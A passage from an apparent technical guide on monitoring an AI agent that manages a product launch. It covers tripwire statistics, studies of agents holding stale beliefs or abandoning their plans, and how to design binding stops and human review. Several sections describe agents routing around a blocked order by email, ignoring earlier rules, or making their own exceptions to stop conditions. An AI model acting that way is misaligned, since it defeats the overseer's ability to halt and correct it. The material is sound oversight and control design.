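An alarm triggered by an average of exactly 900 is right only a third of the time. The 80 percent in the earlier comparison is higher because it covers all alarms, including those from averages far below 900.

By the 2.5 percent rule, the agent should stop at an average just under 950. A limit of 950 would catch 98 percent of falls to 850, but it would also stop 40 percent of healthy launches at least once. That would be worthwhile if a stop cost only $2,000, but it probably costs more because the agent places no orders during the review. Missing one Monday order leaves the wholesaler 1,000 units short two weeks later, and if there is no spare stock, a healthy launch loses $20,000 of margin.

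If a stop costs $22,000 in total, the cost rule gives a threshold of 27.5 percent, which corresponds to an average of about 905. The $22,000 is a slight overestimate, since a failing launch loses little by missing an order. A limit of 900 is therefore about right, but because stopping is expensive, not because the launch breaks even there. If the wholesaler kept a week's spare stock, a stop would be much cheaper and the limit should be closer to 950.

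The least reliable input is the 10 percent, which the wholesaler would have to estimate from earlier launches. Changing it moves the limit only a little, to about 892 at 5 percent or about 918 at 20 percent.

### Firing early enough

To cancel for free by the end of week 6, the wholesaler needs the tripwire to fire by the end of week 4. If demand is weak from the first week, the four-week rule has a full window of data by then. If demand is instead healthy for two weeks and falls to 850 at the start of week 3, the weekly rule has a 50 percent chance of firing in each of the next two weeks, so it fires in time with a probability of 75 percent. The four-week rule is right more often when it fires, but its average still includes two healthy weeks. The expected average is therefore 925, and it has only a 31 percent chance of being below 900 in time.

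Recalculating the four-week average every week doesn't help here, because the first window made up entirely of weak weeks, weeks 3 to 6, ends after the last day for giving notice. A more sophisticated formula wouldn't help either, because two weeks of sales don't contain enough information. Even a test designed in advance to use only weeks 3 and 4, with the same 2.3 percent chance of a false alarm, would catch the fall only 55 percent of the time.

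The wholesaler can accept more false alarms or try to get more time. If the overseer could finish a review in a day, the agent could wait for most of week 5's sales. The supplier might also agree to a later cancellation date for a small fee. Alternatively, the wholesaler can let a single week below 850 trigger a one-hour check, such as looking up competitors' prices and calling a few customers, while the agent keeps working. A 56 percent chance of at least one false alarm over twelve weeks is acceptable when the check is that short.

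For some assumptions, no tripwire can give enough warning. Dewar and colleagues have a short procedure for spotting these, which they use to decide whether an organization should take a protective action now or can wait. Planners first ask whether there will be warning that the assumption is failing, and whether it will come early enough for the action to work. If so, they can wait. If there will be no warning, they ask whether the action would still help if taken quickly after the failure. If it wouldn't, or if the warning would come too late, they should consider acting now.

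Waiting to see whether the supplier goes bankrupt is risky, because the bankruptcy might come without notice and finding a new supplier might take six weeks. A tripwire on the bankruptcy would alert the overseer only when the launch was already in trouble. The wholesaler would do better to arrange a second supplier before week 1.

### Looking at the figures every week

The four-week rule does not use the sales figures until week 4, even if the first two weeks are disastrous. Checking the average every week against the same statistical standard would detect a problem sooner, but each check adds another chance of a false alarm, as McPherson showed for clinical trials. Companies have the same problem when they compare two versions of a web page. *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing* reports that stopping at the first apparent difference raised the false-positive rate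 from the intended 5 percent to above 8 percent with two looks at the data, and to 11 percent with four.

Group-sequential boundaries solve this by dividing one allowance for false alarms among a fixed number of looks. Let z be the number of standard errors by which the average is below the forecast. After k weeks, that is (1,000 − average) / (100 / √k). *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes two common boundaries for evenly spaced looks. Pocock's has the same limit at every look:

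stop if z > c.

O'Brien and Fleming's is strict at first and becomes more lenient as data accumulate. With K looks in total, it is

stop if z > c × √(K / k).

Each method has its own constant c, chosen to keep the chance of a false alarm across all the looks combined at the level the planners want. For four looks and a total false-alarm rate of 2.5 percent, c is about 2.36 for Pocock and 2.02 for O'Brien and Fleming. The limits on the average so far, in units sold, are as follows.

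| End of week | Pocock: stop if the average is below | O'Brien–Fleming: stop if the average is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 764 | 595 |
| 2 | 833 | 798 |
| 3 | 864 | 865 |
| 4 | 882 | 899 |

Under the O'Brien–Fleming limits, the agent stops as soon as total sales are about 405 units behind the forecast, however many weeks that takes. The week 4 limit is almost the same as in the four-week rule, so adding the earlier checks barely reduces the sensitivity of the week 4 check. In the launch, sales of 870, 830 and 880 put the total 420 units behind, so the tripwire would fire at the end of week 3 instead of week 4, giving two weeks' warning instead of one. The earlier checks would help much less if demand fell in week 3, because the total would still include two weeks of normal sales.

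Trial designers choose their boundary before the trial starts, but *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments* explains that they can change the number and timing of looks during the trial if they have specified a spending function beforehand. This is a formula for how much of the false-alarm allowance they may have used up by the time a given share of the data is in. The wholesaler could use one if a sales report arrived late. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes that an older sequential test, proposed by Abraham Wald in 1945, may never reach a decision, however many looks are taken, if the truth lies between the two hypotheses it compares. For a launch with a true mean of 925, the answer could easily come after week 6.

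A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, is better suited to a fall that might begin at any time. Factories use it to detect small, lasting changes in a production process. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that it adds up deviations from the target, subtracts an allowance each time, and goes back to zero whenever the total becomes negative. Good weeks from long ago therefore can't hide a recent decline. For a fall in sales, the formula is

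S(n) = max(0, S(n − 1) + (target − sales in week n) − k), starting from S(0) = 0,

and the chart signals when S(n) is greater than a limit h. The best allowance k is half the change that one wants to detect. For a fall from 1,000 to 850, k is 75 units, so each week adds 925 minus that week's sales. According to Bourazas's table, a limit of 2.48 standard deviations, or 248 units, gives one false alarm every 200 weeks on average. That is about a 6 percent chance in twelve weeks, close to the 6.7 percent of the four-week rule.

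With the launch figures, the total is 55 after week 1, then 150, 195 and 300, so the chart signals at the end of week 4. By an approximation from Bourazas, the chart takes about four weeks on average to detect a fall to 850. A single-week limit with equally rare false alarms would have to be 742 units, and it would take about seven weeks to detect the same fall. A 1986 proof shows that, for a change of a known size, no other chart with the same false-alarm rate is faster on average. But if demand falls in week 3, the chart would probably miss the deadline, because it would signal by the end of week 4 only about three times in ten.

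A single-week limit detects sudden large changes faster than a CUSUM does. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares a CUSUM with a chart that signals only when one measurement is more than three standard deviations from the target. The CUSUM takes about 10 measurements on average to detect a change of one standard deviation, while the single-measurement chart takes 44. For a change of three standard deviations, the averages are 2.6 and 2.0. Factories often use both charts together.

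The chapter also describes starting the total at half the limit, instead of zero, when a process restarts after a stop. The CUSUM then detects a change of one standard deviation in 6.4 measurements instead of 10.4, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 measurements to 430. The wholesaler could do the same after a review, in case the repair to the warehouse system didn't work.

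All these rates assume that one week's sales are independent of the next week's, which is often false. A holiday or an advertising campaign can affect several weeks in a row. Bourazas gives the example of a chart that should have one false alarm every 200 measurements, but has one every 38 if neighboring measurements have a correlation of 0.5. The same correlation would raise the four-week rule's false-alarm rate from 2.3 percent to about 8 percent per window. The wholesaler should therefore compare the calculated rates with past sales before relying on them.

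For the register, the wholesaler chooses the four-week mean below 900. This rule gives a warning a week later than the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, but the sales manager can check it by adding up four numbers. The margin entry uses the same windows, with a limit of $18,000 a week. If more money were at stake, the O'Brien–Fleming boundary would probably be worth the extra explanation.

### How false alarms add up

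A false-alarm rate that is fine for one tripwire can be far too high for ten. Suppose that each of ten independent tripwires has a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each week. The chance of at least one false alarm in a given week is then 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. A healthy twelve-week launch has a 91 percent chance of at least one false alarm, and the average is 2.4. If each led to a week-long review, the agent would spend about a fifth of the launch waiting, and the overseer might well stop taking alarms seriously.

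Setting every threshold further from the forecast would reduce false alarms, but the tripwires would also miss more real problems. To keep the chance of any false alarm in twelve weeks to 10 percent, each tripwire could have a false-alarm rate of only 0.09 percent a week. On a bell curve, that puts the limit 3.1 standard deviations from the forecast. For weekly sales, the limit would be 687 units, and if demand fell to 850, the tripwire would catch the drop in only 5 percent of weeks.

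Most of the false alarms come from the noisy signals, which the wholesaler can average over longer periods or use to trigger a cheap check that doesn't stop the agent. An alarm about an invoice for more than $40 a unit or a change to the cancellation clause is nearly always real, so those entries add very little to the total. The avoidable loss also differs between entries. An assumption whose failure would cost $5,000 doesn't justify a $22,000 stop, however likely the failure is, so it should stay in the register without a tripwire.

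The figures for ten tripwires also depend on the signals being independent. Signals that tend to cross their limits together cause fewer separate stops. If all ten tripwires always fired at once, there would be a false alarm in only 2 percent of weeks, but the ten would catch nothing that one alone would miss.

### Assumptions without a number

Some load-bearing assumptions don't have a quantity to watch. For these, the wholesaler can use an event, as the cancellation entry does. The event has to be worded as testably as the delivery entry. "Competition increases" is too vague, but "a competitor sells a product of the same size and warranty below $55 on its own website for seven days in a row" would work. To find bad wording quickly, the wholesaler can describe ten past episodes to two colleagues and ask each separately which ones would have fired the tripwire. If they disagree on three or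 four, the entry needs rewriting.

If no event is clear enough to serve as a tripwire, the register can contain a question with a date. For example, the sales director's support for the product is important, but no system records it. The entry could say that on Friday of week 3 the overseer will ask the director, "If we hadn't started this launch, would you approve it today with the same budget?" Any answer other than yes fires the tripwire. The date leaves time for a review before the deadline, and the wording prompts the director to make a fresh decision instead of defending the old one.

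The director might say yes out of politeness, or because the launch was the director's idea. The buyer who insists that an offer is final presents the same difficulty. An action that commits resources, such as keeping the product in next quarter's budget, would be a more reliable sign than a reassuring answer, if it comes early enough.

Other assumptions depend on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive, as with the peacekeeping missions. For the assumption that the safety regulator won't object to the product, the wholesaler could ask three people in week 4 to estimate separately the probability of an objection before week 12, and stop if the middle estimate is above a limit. The cost rule can supply the limit. If the avoidable loss is again $80,000 and a stop costs $22,000, the limit is 27.5 percent, which people can probably distinguish from 5 percent. They would have much more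 trouble judging whether a probability is above 2.5 percent, so this method works best when a stop is expensive compared with the loss it might prevent. When a stop is cheap, the wholesaler can skip the estimates and schedule a review.

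## Watching the assumptions and stopping the agent

During the twelve weeks, someone or something has to compare the register with the incoming figures and stop the agent when a figure crosses its limit. Agents often keep relying on an assumption after it has stopped being true, so the agent may be a poor choice for this job even though it already reads the sales report every Monday.

### Can an agent watch its own assumptions?

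*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) took tasks that agents could do and lengthened them until the agents failed. Its test suite, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, both released in 2025, failed in 1,995 of 3,132 runs. On the robot tasks, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93 percent at the shortest length to 7 percent at the longest.

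A language model then sorted the failures into seven categories. One category, "false assumption," covers cases where an agent treats something as true without checking it. For example, an agent counting customer reviews saw "126 records found" on a report organized by product and gave 126 as the number of reviews.

The paper gives no overall share for false assumptions. On the web tasks, they made up 5.4 percent of Claude's failures and 1.4 percent of GPT-5-mini's. On the database tasks, they made up 7.5 percent of GPT-5-mini's. Planning errors were far more common, at 46.5 percent of all Claude's failures and 64.9 percent of GPT-5-mini's.

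The low shares probably understate the problem. Each failure seems to have one main label, so a false assumption that led to a bad plan may count as a planning error. HORIZON has a separate category for disturbances in the environment and changes that the agent fails to detect, which accounts for 32.5 percent of Claude's failures. Failures caused by an assumption that was true in week 0 but false by week 3 would mostly belong there. The labels are also fairly uncertain. The researchers compared the model's labels with a person's on only 40 failures, although the two agreed well.

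*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests for outdated beliefs more directly. The researchers wrote 400 scenarios in which a user's later remark implies that an earlier one is out of date. In one, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The researchers buried both remarks in a long chat history and gave the model three separate prompts. In the first, they asked directly whether the user still cycles to work. In the second, they took the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day. In the third, they made a practical request that mentioned neither remark, such as asking for a commuting plan for the week.

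In the table, the figure before each slash is for later remarks about the same fact, such as a new flat in another city, and the figure after it is for remarks about a different fact that affects the old one, such as the broken leg.

| Model | Direct question | False premise | Practical request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92% / 69% | 30% / 14% | 71% / 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76% / 42% | 4% / 3.5% | 39% / 23% | 31.3% |
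| GPT-5.4 | 35% / 9% | 2% / 2% | 29% / 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30% / 9.5% | 0% / 0% | 11% / 1.5% | 8.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest among the ordinary models. The other models that Chao and colleagues tested, including Llama 3.3, MiniMax-M2.5, and smaller versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini, scored between 2.6 and 22.4 percent.

The false-premise column is the most worrying for the launch. "Order next week's 1,000 units" contains the premise that customers still want 1,000 units, and an agent that follows its plan gives itself an instruction like this every Monday. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right 92 percent of the time when asked directly about the same fact, rejected the false premise only 30 percent of the time. If the wholesaler does use a language model to check an assumption, it should therefore ask about the assumption directly and separately, rather than rely on the model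 to object while placing an order.

Giving the model the newer information doesn't solve the problem either. LightMem, an add-on that stores and retrieves a model's memories, found the newer remark for 77.5 percent of the false-premise prompts, but the model still answered 99 percent of those prompts incorrectly.

These scenarios are harder than the wholesaler's problem in one way, because Chao and colleagues hid the changes in everyday conversation, whereas the register states each assumption and its limit. The models they tested are no longer the newest, but a newer one had a related weakness. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, had one model plan and another act in grid-based puzzles. If a step is blocked, the acting model should hand it back to the planner. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in its first response only 0.4 percent of the time. When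 the researchers added relevant facts about the puzzle, the rate rose to 94.5 percent, whereas random facts or irrelevant text made no real difference. The model could evidently draw the right conclusion once it had the facts, so its main difficulty was establishing them.

### Making the agent better at noticing

One remedy is to have the agent check the world before it acts. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, built an agent that can use a step to look up the true value of one of its beliefs. It prioritizes beliefs that matter to the task, that the next action depends on, that it has not checked recently, or that it reports being unsure about. In a simulated world of connected software tools, 43.1 percent of its beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3 percent for an agent that checked on a fixed schedule.

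The gain was smaller in the two worlds that involved locations and routes, where the scores were 34.1 percent with the checks and 30.3 percent in the comparison. In a separate comparison in those worlds, an agent that never checked anything scored 38.7 percent, so the checks may not have helped there at all. Song and Cai used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might make better use of the checks.

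Their most useful result for a register is about which beliefs to check. Accuracy fell to 27.1 percent when the agent ignored a belief's importance, and to 31.0 percent when it ignored whether the next action depended on the belief. The register already covers both, since it lists the load-bearing assumptions and the steps that depend on them. The agent's confidence was a poorer guide. An agent that checks only the beliefs it doubts will miss any wrong beliefs it is confident about.

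Checking also takes time away from the work. When Song and Cai removed the agent's uncertainty from the priority score, the accuracy of its beliefs rose to 48.8 percent, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 20.5 to 8.2 percent.

Another remedy is to have the model that carries out a plan check the planner's premises. Li and colleagues had both models fill in the same short form about the current state of the puzzle, such as where an object is. A program compared the forms. If they differed, it paused all actions, and the models then discussed the disputed facts. In one set of puzzles, this raised the success rate from 38.6 to 54.4 percent, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the planner and GPT-5.6 Terra as the actor.

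This comparison can't detect an error that both models share. If a fault in the sales system makes a bad week look normal, both will write "1,000 units" and continue. In another test, Li and colleagues gave the same two models correct facts directly from the simulator, and success rose from 47.2 to 84.1 percent. Their method also lets the models continue when the discussion reaches its length limit, even if they still disagree. That is reasonable for a puzzle but not for a tripwire, where only the overseer can decide to continue.

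The agent can also keep an explicit record of what it takes to be true. *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents maintain a list of facts about the world and of what they still had to find out or do. After every step, a checker compares new entries with the rest of the list and with the evidence. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, the model Qwen3.7-Plus succeeded 88.8 percent of the time with this method and 72.4 percent with the best alternative. Without the checker, the success rate was 73.9 percent, so writing the beliefs down helped little unless they were also checked.

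The gain on the same tasks was much smaller for GLM-5.3, from 95.5 to 97.0 percent, because that model already did well. On a benchmark of faults in computer systems, Qwen3.7-Plus correctly diagnosed 38.8 percent of cases, up from 28.2 percent, but the method used about five times as much text as giving the model its full history.

Chao and colleagues tested a similar idea on their own scenarios. Their prototype checks whether each old memory is still valid when new information arrives, rather than when a question is asked. It raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68.0 percent. Scores rose most on false premises, from 0 percent to 75 percent or more, and almost as much on direct questions. But on practical requests the model scored only 32 percent for the same fact and 43 percent for related facts, so it still often failed to act on what it had recorded.

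The wholesaler could reasonably use any of these remedies, and a warning from the agent should be enough to start a review. But the lack of a warning is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A short program that compares a four-week average with 900 makes far fewer mistakes than the agent, and it isn't also responsible for completing the launch.

### Does the agent still follow the plan?

The register lists the assumptions behind a particular plan, so it becomes less useful if the agent departs from that plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had versions of three models, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4, write a plan and then carry it out with a general-purpose agent program that did not enforce it. The tasks involved websites, software repairs and simulated household work. An automated check counted a plan as followed if the agent completed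 its steps in the stated order, even if it took other actions in between.

By this generous standard, the agents followed their plans in 12 to 68 percent of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. They followed longer plans much less often. On one set of web tasks, DeepSeek-V4 followed 73 percent of its shortest plans but only 6 percent of those with more than ten steps.

Departing from a plan can be sensible, for example when a step has become unnecessary. But Oota and colleagues found that programs enforcing the chosen type of plan raised the success rate from 48 to 92 percent on the household tasks and from 36 to 44 percent on the software repairs. Part of this gain may come from the extra structure these programs add, such as trying several candidate plans.

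For the launch, a monitor should compare the agent's actions with the steps in the register. Suppose in week 3 the agent starts selling through a second online marketplace, which lets customers return goods for 90 days. Sales go up, but the launch now relies on a low return rate, and no entry in the register covers that. A rule that the agent must stop before taking any type of action that isn't in the plan would give the overseer a chance to add an entry for the return rate.

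### How a separate monitor works

PLANEX1, the robot supervisor from 1971, checked before every action whether the rest of the plan could still work. In 1972, Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson gave this check a convenient form, the triangle table, which lists the facts each action needs and those it makes true. A program can use the table to find, at any point in the plan, all the facts that the remaining actions need but won't produce themselves.

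Before each step, the program starts at the end of the plan and works backward until it finds a point where all these facts hold. The robot continues from there. If someone has pushed a box into place, the robot skips the steps for moving it. If a box has slipped out of place, the robot goes back and pushes it again. If the program finds no such point, the robot needs a new plan.

A triangle table contains what the actions need, but not why the planner chose them. In 1998, Manuela Veloso, Martha Pollack and Michael Cox proposed also monitoring the planner's reasons, including the facts that had led it to reject an alternative. Suppose the agent chose a supplier at $40 a unit because a competitor had quoted $43. If the competitor lowers its price to $38, every order can still go through, but the chosen supplier is no longer the cheaper one. A monitor on the competitor's price would detect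 the drop, and the planner would then reconsider the plan. Tripwires are most like these monitors, except that a person reconsiders the plan.

When an agent works through software tools, the natural place for a monitor is between the agent and the tools. To place an order, for example, the agent has to send a request to the order system, and another program can check the request first. In the launch, this could work as follows.

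1. Every Monday morning, the monitor collects the latest figures through its own accounts, which can read the data but not change it.
2. It checks that the figures are complete and cover the right dates.
3. It calculates each signal that is due, using the formula in the frozen register, and saves the inputs and the result.
4. If every signal is within its limit, it issues a permit that lets the agent order stock until the following Monday.
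5. If a signal has crossed its limit, or if data are missing, it issues no permit, withdraws any that are still valid and alerts the overseer.
6. Whenever the agent submits an order, the order system looks for a valid permit and refuses the order if there isn't one.

The permit has to expire by itself. If the monitor could only send a stop command, the agent could continue if the monitor crashed. With expiring permits, orders stop within a week of a crash, and a shorter permit would stop them sooner.

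Most entries can be checked by comparing two numbers. The cancellation entry is harder because somebody has to read the supplier's messages and notice any that affect the contract. A language model can read them first, preferably a different model from the agent's, with no access to the agent's reasoning. Based on Chao and colleagues' results, the monitor should ask the model, "What notice does the contract now require, and is there a fee?" A question that begins "Since we can still cancel for free" would make a wrong answer more likely. The company lawyer can then review any message the model is unsure about and a random sample of the rest.

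### Where the figures come from

A separate monitor is of little use if it relies on the agent's account of events. If the agent writes a weekly summary and the monitor reads only that, any mistake in the summary will mislead both. The monitor should take sales from the sales system and delivery dates from the warehouse's receipts, and the agent should have no permission to edit either. Withholding that permission also prevents accidents, such as an agent deleting genuine sales while tidying up duplicate records.

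Two sources are more informative if they don't fail for the same reason. The sales report and a chart made from it will always agree. The payment company's record of money received is more independent, since a fault in the wholesaler's software is unlikely to affect it. If the sales system shows 1,000 units and the payments cover only 850, the monitor should treat the difference as a reason to stop the agent, even though neither figure is necessarily wrong.

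Independent sources can still miss the same fault. If the warehouse system wrongly shows the product as out of stock, both the sales system and the payment company will correctly report low sales. To detect this fault, the wholesaler needs a different kind of signal, such as a daily test of whether the product page accepts an order.

### How often to check

The longest delay before an alert is the time between checks plus the time the data take to arrive. Suppose an order placed on Monday of week 1 hasn't arrived. It becomes more than 14 days old on Tuesday of week 3. A monitor that checks deliveries only on Mondays would detect this six days later, while a daily check would detect it the same day and take almost no extra work.

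The rule for the demand entry needs four full weeks of sales, so daily checks would be useless. A rule applied more often would need stricter limits to avoid extra false alarms. The other entries don't need a timetable, because the monitor can check the unit cost whenever an invoice arrives, before anyone pays it, and the cancellation terms before the agent accepts any offer from the supplier.

It should also repeat the relevant checks just before any step that is expensive to undo. In week 4, an order placed on Monday morning commits the wholesaler to $40,000 of stock. If the weekly check of the delivery and cost entries ran that afternoon, it would be too late for that order.

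### When the data don't arrive

Suppose the sales report for week 4 never comes. In many programming languages, a comparison with a missing value returns "false," so a monitor that checks whether average sales are below 900 would not raise an alarm. Other programs count the missing week as zero sales, which can cause a false alarm, or copy the previous week's figure, which can hide a fall in sales. The person who writes the monitor has to specify how it handles missing data, because otherwise it will follow the software's default.

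To be safe, the tripwire should fire when data is missing. The agent may continue only while there is evidence that the assumption holds, and a missing report provides none. Otherwise, the agent could also easily disable the tripwire by accident, for example by changing a setting in the sales system and breaking the weekly export that the monitor relies on.

A strict version of the safe rule would cause too many stops. If 5 percent of weekly reports are late, stopping the agent at the first delay gives a 46 percent chance of at least one needless stop in twelve weeks. If nine out of ten late reports arrive within a day, having the monitor wait a day before stopping the agent lowers that chance to about 6 percent. During that day, the monitor asks the entry's owner to find the report.

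The wait has to fit within the warning time. In week 2, a day's delay in the sales figures hardly matters because the demand rule isn't due yet. At the end of week 4, the wholesaler has only a week for the whole review, so the owner should start reviewing within hours. The agent can keep serving customers during the wait, but it shouldn't place the next order until the report has arrived.

Data can also be out of date. Each figure therefore needs a date, and the monitor should reject a report that has today's file name but last week's sales. The supplier's tracking page may also show "in transit" for ten days because nobody has updated it.

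### Making the stop binding

The simplest way to stop an agent is to tell it in advance when to stop, but this relies on the agent remembering the rule and applying it at the right moment. Wang and colleagues describe an email agent that was told at the start never to respond to requests from outside domains. After hundreds of routine messages, it answered a polite request from outside, even though the instruction was still in the text the model was processing.

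An agent may also make its own exceptions to such a rule. Told to stop if average sales are below 900, it might decide that a week with a public holiday doesn't count. The exception could be reasonable, but the overseer should consider it during the review. The order system should block the order whatever the agent concludes.

The stop should therefore remove the permissions the agent needs for the paused work, and the wholesaler has to block every other way to get the same result. If the agent can't use the order system but can still write to the supplier, it may treat the refusal as a technical fault and email the order. It may not intend to evade the stop, since the wholesaler normally wants it to work around faults. The supplier should accept only orders with a number issued by the order system, and the refusal message should state that the stop is deliberate.

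Some work may also continue after the agent is stopped. The agent may have scheduled a price cut for Saturday, set up a repeating order, or passed tasks to other agents that have their own permissions. Listing these in week 0 would avoid having to search for them in week 4. The system that withdraws the agent's permissions should cancel or suspend this work at the same time.

The agent should keep its permission to read data, because it knows the details of the plan and can help the overseer find out why sales are low. Only the overseer should be able to restore the other permissions. If sales recover to 1,020 in week 5, while the review is still going on, the monitor must not restart the agent, because one good week is weak evidence about demand and the overseer may already have found another problem.

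### What stops and what continues

A stop should prevent the agent from making new commitments while the wholesaler meets the ones it already has. Switching everything off would be simple, but it would harm customers and the wholesaler's reputation.

| Activity in the launch | During a stop after the demand tripwire |
|---|---|
| New orders to the supplier | Stop |
| Price changes and new discounts | Stop |
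| New advertising and changes to the contract | Stop |
| Sales from existing stock at the current price | Continue |
| Shipping, refunds and replies to customers | Continue |
| Receipt and payment of earlier deliveries | Continue |
| Collection of sales and delivery figures | Continue |

Which actions the agent should stop depends on which assumption has failed. If a safety regulator objects to the product, sales should stop too, and customer messages become more urgent. If the supplier disputes the cancellation clause, the agent shouldn't send the supplier anything until the lawyer has read the messages, but it can still change the prices. The register's response field should therefore define what "stop" means for each entry.

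The agent also needs a safe resting state, a point at which it can leave the work for a week without making things worse. A tripwire may fire before the agent reaches one. For example, the agent might have lowered the price on the website but not yet in the checkout, so customers see $55 but pay $60. Undoing the website change would take a minute, and the monitor should let the agent, or a small separate program, do that before withdrawing the permission. The simplest solution is to group such steps so that either all of them happen or none do.

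A resting state can last only a limited time. The orders from weeks 3 and 4 arrive in weeks 5 and 6, so the wholesaler can keep selling for two weeks without placing a new order. Missing the Monday order in week 5 would leave a gap in supply in week 7, though the 600 units left unsold in weeks 1 to 4 would fill part of it. Each further missed order would add another gap. The first alert should show the overseer these dates next to the deadline for cancelling the contract.

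### Pausing for a week

A review may last several days, so the pause has to survive a computer restart. An agent that waits for an answer in a running program would lose its place if the program crashed. In a durable pause, the system saves the agent's progress to a database and shuts the agent down. When the overseer's decision arrives, the system loads the saved progress and restarts the agent.

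The saved record should include the completed steps, any requests still waiting for a reply, and the figures that triggered the tripwire. Some agent frameworks resume by running the interrupted step again from its beginning. If the agent had sent an order just before the pause, it could then send it again, and the wholesaler would receive 2,000 units. Giving each order a unique number before the agent sends it prevents this, because the order system ignores any order whose number it has already received.

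The world will also have changed during the pause, so the agent's saved notes may contain a shipping quote that expired on Wednesday or a competitor's price from the previous week. The agent should look up all the current figures before its first action. The results on outdated beliefs suggest that the system should also delete the old figures from the notes, or at least mark them as outdated, because a model may otherwise use them even when it also has the new ones.

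### If nobody answers

If the tripwire fires on Sunday evening at the end of week 4 while the overseer is on holiday, a pause without a time limit could easily last until the following Monday. The cancellation deadline would pass while the agent was paused, so the wholesaler would lose its chance to cancel for free without anyone having decided to keep the contract.

The register should therefore name a deputy with the authority to end the plan, and specify when the alert goes to them. In the launch, the system could alert the deputy if the overseer has not replied by noon on Monday, and the sales director if nobody has started a review by Tuesday morning. Clicking "seen" on a phone shouldn't end these alerts, because a person can do that and then forget about it. The alerts should continue until someone has taken responsibility for the review, and start again if nobody has made a decision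 by the agreed date.

The wholesaler should also decide in week 0 what happens if none of them has answered by Friday of week 5. The agent should stay stopped, because letting it continue after a long silence would reward the wholesaler for ignoring alarms. The cancellation is harder to decide, because sending notice automatically could end a healthy launch over a warehouse fault, but doing nothing could cost $80,000. With average sales of 850, the earlier estimate gave a 91 percent chance that demand really was weak, so sending notice is probably the better default. But because sending notice goes further than stopping the agent, the overseer should have approved it explicitly before the agent started.

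## What the person does when a tripwire fires

The launch agent stops on Sunday evening at the end of week 4. On Monday morning, the overseer opens an alert showing that sales averaged 850 units a week, below the limit of 900. In an attached message, the agent recommends cutting the price from $60 to $55, predicts that sales will go back up to 1,000 units a week, and asks for permission to resume. If the overseer clicks "approve" because the advice sounds sensible, the agent will be working again within a minute, and nobody will have re-examined the plan.

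Taking away the agent's permissions makes it wait for a person, but experiments on how people check AI systems suggest that many overseers would click to approve without thinking.

### Why people accept an agent's plan

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough, even when other evidence contradicts it. AI researchers often call the resulting behavior "overreliance". *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes it as following an AI's wrong suggestion when the person would have decided better alone.

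*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied how people review an agent's plans. The study gave 248 people six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying off a credit card, and an agent that ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a much weaker model than current ones. The agent's plan was sound for three tasks and flawed for the other three. Some participants could edit the plan and others could not. All of them said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct result. Depending on the task and the group, 75 to 97 percent of these judgments were right for the sound plans, but only 3 to 27 percent were right for the flawed ones. Letting people edit the plans didn't improve their judgments.

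The lowest figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because He and colleagues counted trust as a mistake whenever a plan was less than perfect. Trusting the flawed credit card plan was fairly reasonable, since it still produced the right result in 78 percent of runs without human help. The currency task is better evidence, because the agent failed every time unless someone changed the plan. The task required two transactions, but the plan put both into one step, and the agent could carry out only one action per step. Only 11 to 27 percent of judgments about this plan were right, and when people could edit it, the agent succeeded in 10 to 13 percent of runs. The participants had learned the one-action rule in a short tutorial, which may explain why so many missed the error.

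Experience doesn't necessarily help. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. This is risky because the agents that Oota and colleagues tested often departed from their own plans.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, in which employees of a large technology company checked the work of a web-browsing agent. In the first study, one of the agent's tasks was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't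 using the official website but decided to trust it anyway.

In the second study, participants used different summaries to judge finished answers. They recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks also differed between the summaries, so the comparison is only suggestive. But people who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable.

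The third study is the most relevant to an assumption register, and its results are discouraging. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues added the list of requirements and assumptions to the agent's normal display. People who found an error took an average of 230 seconds with the list, compared with 271 without it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77 percent with the list and 73 percent without. However, when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it.

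With 12 participants, the study could easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy. The list also repeated the agent's mistakes, because it showed a green check mark for any requirement the agent claimed to have met. A tripwire avoids this problem, since it fires on figures that the agent didn't supply and identifies one assumption to investigate. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a written list of assumptions will make reviewers careful.

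### How approving becomes a habit

Reviewers also get used to approving requests. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before running a command. Anthropic's post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these requests, and the company's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent.

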